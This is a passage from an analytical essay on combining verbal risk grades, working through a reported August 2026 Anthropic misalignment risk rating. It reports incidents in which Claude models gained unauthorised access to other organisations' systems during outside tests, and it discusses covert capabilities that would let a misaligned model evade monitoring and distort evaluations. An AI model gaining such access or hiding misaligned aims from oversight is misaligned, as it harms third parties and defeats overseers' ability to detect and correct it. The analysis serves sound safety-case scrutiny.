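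With these numbers, full is five times high, high is 20 times medium, and medium is 1,000 times low. Other numbers would also fit the refinement, but the ratios between grades have to grow quickly towards the bottom of the scale. A developer that adopts the refinement is therefore choosing as if it believed that the steps were very uneven, and that they were the same for severity as for likelihood. If its evidence suggests a factor of ten at each step, it would do better to use that.

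The refinement also doesn't solve the problem of the improbable catastrophe. Suppose one state has full possibility and another has low possibility. One plan causes no harm in the first state and a catastrophe in the second, while another causes a trivial harm, graded low, in both. The plans' worst states tie because each combines a low grade with a full one. In the remaining state, only the second plan causes harm, so the refinement prefers the plan that risks a catastrophe, whereas the original rule leaves the two tied.

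### A ceiling for each level of severity

Fargier and Perny suggest another way to avoid a common scale for likelihood and severity. For each level of severity, one can compare how likely each plan is to cause harm at least that bad. A plan is safer if it is no likelier than the other to do so at any level. This method doesn't produce cycles, but it often gives no answer, because one plan may be likelier to cause minor harm and the other likelier to cause a catastrophe.

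A safety case has an easier task because it only has to show that one system is safe enough, not rank every alternative. The developer or its regulator can therefore compare the system with fixed limits instead of a rival plan. For each level of severity, they set a limit on the likelihood of harm at least that bad. The system passes only if it stays under every limit.

The possibilistic rule already contains crude ceilings. A choice has a risk grade of at most λ exactly when every outcome with severity above λ has possibility at most λ, so all harms above that severity share one ceiling and the rest have none. The military matrix has a different ceiling for nearly every severity. Here are the likelihoods at which each matrix grades a single hazard as Medium or lower, under the standard's example ranges.

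| Severity | Military matrix | Lower of the two grades |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | under 1 in a million | under 1 in 1,000 |
| Critical | under 1 in 1,000 | under 1 in 1,000 |
| Marginal | under 1 in 100 | no ceiling |
| Negligible | no ceiling | no ceiling |

For frontier AI, "catastrophic" would need to be split into several levels of severity, each with a stricter limit on likelihood than the one before. The limit that Buhl and colleagues sketch for events that kill at least 1,000 people could be one of these limits.

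Setting the ceilings is still a value judgement, but a narrower one than matching two whole scales. People only have to decide how much likelihood they will tolerate at each level of severity, and a regulator can dispute one ceiling without revisiting the others. A low likelihood of minor harm can't make up for too high a likelihood of catastrophe. The drawback is that a system that narrowly exceeds one ceiling fails even if it is far safer than required at every other level.

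Each ceiling has to apply to the total likelihood across all routes to harm, so it has to be a number and not just a grade such as "very low".

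## Anthropic's August 2026 misalignment rating worked through

These rules can be applied to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" for Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. It supported the rating with a formula, most of whose terms are graded in words.

### The formula and its grades

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that its mitigations fail to prevent. "Expected" means weighted by probability. The company divides the total into three parts:

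total risk = covered + uncovered + engineered

Covered risk comes from misalignment that nobody intended and that does harm through one of eight pathways on Anthropic's list. Uncovered risk comes from unintended misalignment that does harm in some other way. Misalignment is engineered if a person or an AI model caused it on purpose. Anthropic then divides the covered risk again:

covered = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

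Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Pervasive misalignment shows up across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing ought to reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Each of these three parts is a product:

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

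Mowshowitz calls these steps accounting identities, meaning they are true by definition, and doubts that anyone can use them to add up the harm. The steps still let critics identify the term they dispute. But the formula contains no evidence, so the conclusion depends on the grades and on how Anthropic combines them.

| Part of the risk | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
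| Known | high (already observed) | low (Claim 2) | low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown pervasive | very low (Claim 3) | no grade | somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown context-dependent | low, for probability and harm together (Claim 4) | see left | low (Claim 5) |
| Uncovered | no grade (Claim 7) | no grade | no grade |
| Engineered | low, for the whole part (Claim 8) | see left | see left |

Some of these entries involve interpretation. In Claims 5 and 6, Anthropic grades how likely harm is to be mitigated ("likely" and "somewhat likely"), and the table reverses these. Claim 4 is that "expected harm" from context-dependent misalignment is low, which most naturally covers both the probability and the harm. Claim 7 is only that "threat modeling is sufficient", with no grade for the risk that remains if it isn't.

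### Grades made from other grades

Anthropic supports Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", with four sub-claims. It rates this misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments that deliberately produced misaligned models, "somewhat unlikely" based on how it trained its current models, and "unlikely" based on its alignment assessment. The conclusion is stronger than any of the four, so neither the min rule nor the max rule can produce it.

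The conclusion could still be right if the four are separate lines of evidence. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% probability of misalignment, and that each "unlikely" line alone would lower it to 20% and each "somewhat unlikely" line to 35%. If the lines are independent, together they lower it to about 1.8%. If all four reflect the same underlying evidence, they lower it only to about 20%.

In Claim 5, by contrast, the four sub-claims cover different kinds of harm. Anthropic considers three of these "likely to be mitigated" but harm from external use only "somewhat likely". The overall grade is still "likely", which makes sense as a rough weighted average because Anthropic also thinks catastrophic harm is less likely to come from external use than from internal use. A reader would need the weights to check the grade.

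One of those sub-claims depends on four steps. Roughly, a misaligned model would have to act more than once, some of those actions would take place where Anthropic monitors, the monitoring would flag at least one, and staff would respond in time. If each step has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 66%. At 80% a step it is 41%, which is too low to call "likely". Each step would need a chance of about 97% to leave only a tenth of the harm unmitigated.

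Anthropic therefore combines grades in at least three ways within one argument: reinforcing, averaging and chaining. Each can be reasonable where it appears, but all depend on magnitudes that the verbal grades don't specify.

### Combining the grades in three ways

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concludes from its claims that the covered risk is "very low". That rating follows from an order-of-magnitude scale but not from the min or max rules.

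Under the min and max rules, a product takes the lowest grade among its factors and a sum takes the highest grade among its parts. The order-of-magnitude version gives "high" and "somewhat low" rank 0, "low" rank 1 (about one in ten) and "very low" rank 2 (about one in a hundred), then adds the ranks within each product. "Somewhat low" shares a rank with "high" because harm that is only somewhat likely to be mitigated might be left unmitigated nearly half the time. The ungraded harm from pervasive misalignment counts as the worst possible, rank 0.

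| Part of the risk | Min and max | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Known | low | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, very low |
| Unknown pervasive | very low | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2, very low |
| Unknown context-dependent | low | 1 + 1 = 2, very low |
| All covered risk | low | 2, very low |
| Engineered | low | 1, low |
| Covered and engineered | low | 1, low |

The two methods disagree about the covered risk because the min rule doesn't multiply the factors. If little harm would occur and Anthropic would prevent most of it, the result should be smaller than either factor, and the ranks reflect this. Three parts of one in a hundred each add up to three in a hundred, which is still rank 2, so the sum doesn't change the grade. Starting lower on the scale doesn't change the grades either. With "low" at rank 2 and "very low" at rank 3, the covered risk is again very low and the engineered risk low.

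The min rule overstates a product of fractions and the max rule understates a sum, so the "low" they produce together could overstate or understate the risk. It therefore can't be treated as a cautious estimate either.

Working through the rating with probabilities shows how much it depends on how each word is read. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic. A value of 1 means that the worst catastrophe on the scale is certain, and lesser harms count as fractions of it.

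| Word | Low reading | High reading |
|---|---|---|
| somewhat low | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| low | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| very low | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The high readings of "low" and "very low" are close to the top of the IPCC's ranges for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Known misalignment has a probability of 1 in both columns because Anthropic has already observed it. The ungraded harm is again set at 1.

| Part of the risk | Low reading | High reading |
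|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Unknown pervasive | 0.001 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 0.1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |
| Unknown context-dependent | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| All covered risk | 0.0003 | 0.22 |
| Engineered | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Covered and engineered | 0.0103 | 0.52 |

The covered risk is over 700 times greater under the high reading than under the low reading, where it is comfortably "very low". Under the high reading, each of the three parts is below 0.1 and so "very low" by itself, but their sum is not, and adding the engineered part raises the total above "low". Both totals are minimums because they leave out the uncovered risk.

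Presumably nobody at Anthropic thinks there is a 22% chance of the worst catastrophe, but the high readings are ordinary for the individual factors. Someone who says that harm is "likely to be mitigated" may well mean that 30% of it would get through. "Low" can't reasonably mean 30% for the total risk of a catastrophe, so the word probably has a much stricter meaning in the headline than further down in the argument.

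The commensurability problem arises here too, and the formula adds to it because the probability and the unmitigated fraction run from 0 to 1, while harm has no natural maximum. To take the lowest of the three grades or add their ranks, Anthropic would have to say how large a harm counts as "low" and how that compares with a "low" probability. It would also have to define each grade separately for the total. Mowshowitz likewise thinks that "very low", "low" and "medium" risk have no strict definition, which leaves the conclusion partly a matter of impression.

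Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 because Anthropic would probably have failed to mitigate pervasive misalignment that it hadn't noticed. The objection looks correct, since the fraction has to be estimated for a world in which the company has already missed the problem. But replacing "somewhat low" with 1 doesn't change the ranks. It raises the covered risk from 0.0003 to 0.0012 under the low reading, and from 0.22 to 0.28 under the high one.

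### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's headline rating is one grade higher than the rating it derived from its claims. The company attributed the increase to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

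The disclosures presumably include some of the four cases in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic described three of them on 30 July, about two weeks after the period covered by the risk report ended and two weeks before it published the report.

Anthropic could raise the risk grade because of uncertainty without confusing likelihood with confidence, since it defined the risk as expected harm. Expected harm should include the harm that would follow if the argument were wrong, which can account for most of the total even when the chance of error is small. Anthropic's two statements are therefore compatible, because one is about the average over everything that might be true and the other is about what is most likely true.

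Verbal grades provide no way to calculate the size of the adjustment, which depends on how likely the argument is to be wrong and how large the risk would be in that case. The grades give neither figure. Anthropic moved the rating by one grade, but its statements about the incidents don't explain why one grade was the right amount. The company did publish both the grade its argument supported and the grade it settled on, which is much better than publishing only the final grade.

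The decision to raise the risk level was apparently close. Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal documents, Slack channels and code. The Next Web reports that the review described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. A model's review of an assessment of itself warrants caution, but Anthropic published the review's criticisms and called them fair. One criticism was that some evaluations had leaked into training data, which weakens the alignment assessment behind Claim 3.

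Anthropic could instead have accounted for the doubt in the factor it affects. Mowshowitz argues that the incidents count against Anthropic's monitoring because the company noticed them only in a retrospective search after events at OpenAI. That first search also missed a set of transcripts in which Anthropic later found the fourth incident. If this made harm only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated under Claim 5, the ranks for known and context-dependent misalignment would each fall from 2 to 1, and the argument itself would yield a covered risk of "low".

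It is less clear whether the incidents justify that change. They happened in tests built by an outside partner, in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation, so they are weak evidence about how well Anthropic monitors its models' everyday work inside the company. But a reader could at least dispute a new grade for Claim 5, which is much harder to do with a general allowance for uncertainty.

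The same August report contains another change from "very low" to "low", with a more specific cause. Anthropic discovered that filters against biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, and it retroactively raised its February rating for that area. The Next Web reports that automated screening of about 133 million exchanges found 62 high-risk conversations, excluding those from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate testing. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even this higher rating partly reflects lower confidence, because Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk but said that the discovery raised the likelihood of similar problems it didn't know about.

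Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) have since reviewed the misalignment argument for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but METR states that no redactions were made and that the conclusions did not change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR's verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. As with the February rating, a reviewer can agree with the grade without agreeing that the argument establishes it.

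### The engineered part

Mowshowitz objects to the claim that the arguments still support "very low". Claim 8 grades the engineered part of the risk as "low", and the total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall risk was at least "low" before anyone considered the cybersecurity incidents.

All three recombinations agree. The engineered part makes up 97% of the combined figure under the low reading and 58% under the high reading. Yet Anthropic spends about 36 pages on Claims 1 to 6 and less than one on Claim 8. Its case for Claim 8 is essentially that such misalignment would be hard to engineer undetected and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that someone might introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause far more harm than they intended.

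Anthropic uses Claim 8 to justify confining the rest of its analysis to misalignment that nobody intended, so "very low" could be read as applying only to that kind. On that reading, the headline describes a smaller risk than the total in the formula, and a reader would have to know this to interpret it.

The strongest reply is that "low" in Claim 8 sets only an upper limit. Anthropic seems to have used the word this way elsewhere. The engineered risk could then be very low too, and the claims would be consistent with a very low total.

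This means Anthropic doesn't contradict itself, but it doesn't answer the objection. If Anthropic has shown only that one part of the risk is no higher than "low", it can't have shown that the total is lower than "low". A safety case has to establish its conclusion, so "very low" would need a stronger Claim 8 and an argument to support it.

Claim 7 has a worse version of the same problem, because the uncovered part has no grade. Under possibility theory, an assessor who knows nothing about that part would have to treat it as fully possible, and the max rule would give the total the same grade. Anthropic does know something, since it searched for other pathways and judged its list sufficient. Mowshowitz objects that dealing with eight dangers one has already thought of is poor evidence about the rest. It would be better evidence if the eight had been a held-out test set, meaning cases Anthropic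 had not considered when it designed its defences.

### One claim behind many grades

Claim 1, that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", doesn't appear in the formula. Covert capabilities are, roughly, abilities that would let a model act on misaligned aims without Anthropic's oversight detecting it. Much of the evidence for the other claims is that Anthropic has looked for serious misalignment and not found it, which is reassuring only if such misalignment would have been visible.

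Most of the claims in the table share this dependence. For Claim 2, Anthropic relies on the misalignment it has seen being representative of all the misalignment present. For Claims 3 and 4, it relies partly on the absence of worse behaviour in earlier models and in tests, and for Claim 5 on monitoring. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. The first limitation Anthropic lists for its analysis is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

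Multiplying the factors as though their errors were independent therefore overstates the strength of the evidence. In the earlier example for Claim 3, four lines of evidence, treated as independent, brought the probability of pervasive misalignment down to 1.8%. Suppose all four depend on Claim 1, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false they provide no information and the probability stays at 50%. The overall probability is then 6.6%, most of which comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false.

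The effect on the covered risk can be larger. If the risk is 0.0003 (the low reading) when Claim 1 is true and 0.1 when it is false, a 1% chance that it is false raises the covered risk to 0.0013. That is more than four times as high and above the 0.001 used for "very low". A 30% chance, the high reading of "unlikely", raises it to 0.03. For the covered risk to stay below 0.001, Anthropic would need to be about 99.3% confident in Claim 1, which is more confidence than "unlikely" usually conveys.

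The figure of 0.1 may be far too high. A model with strong covert capabilities does no harm unless it is also misaligned, and some evidence about how training shapes a model's aims would still hold if Claim 1 were false. If the risk were only 0.005 when Claim 1 is false, a 1% chance of its being false would barely matter. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise sceptical of the argument, thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but expects it to become less so. He also notes that the evidence for it comes from evaluations, whose results covert capabilities could distort.

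Anthropic could show how much its rating depends on Claim 1 by grading every factor twice, first assuming the claim is true and then assuming it is false, and giving a probability, or at least an upper limit, for the second case. Comparing the grades would also show readers which evidence for low risk doesn't depend on Anthropic's ability to see what its models are doing.
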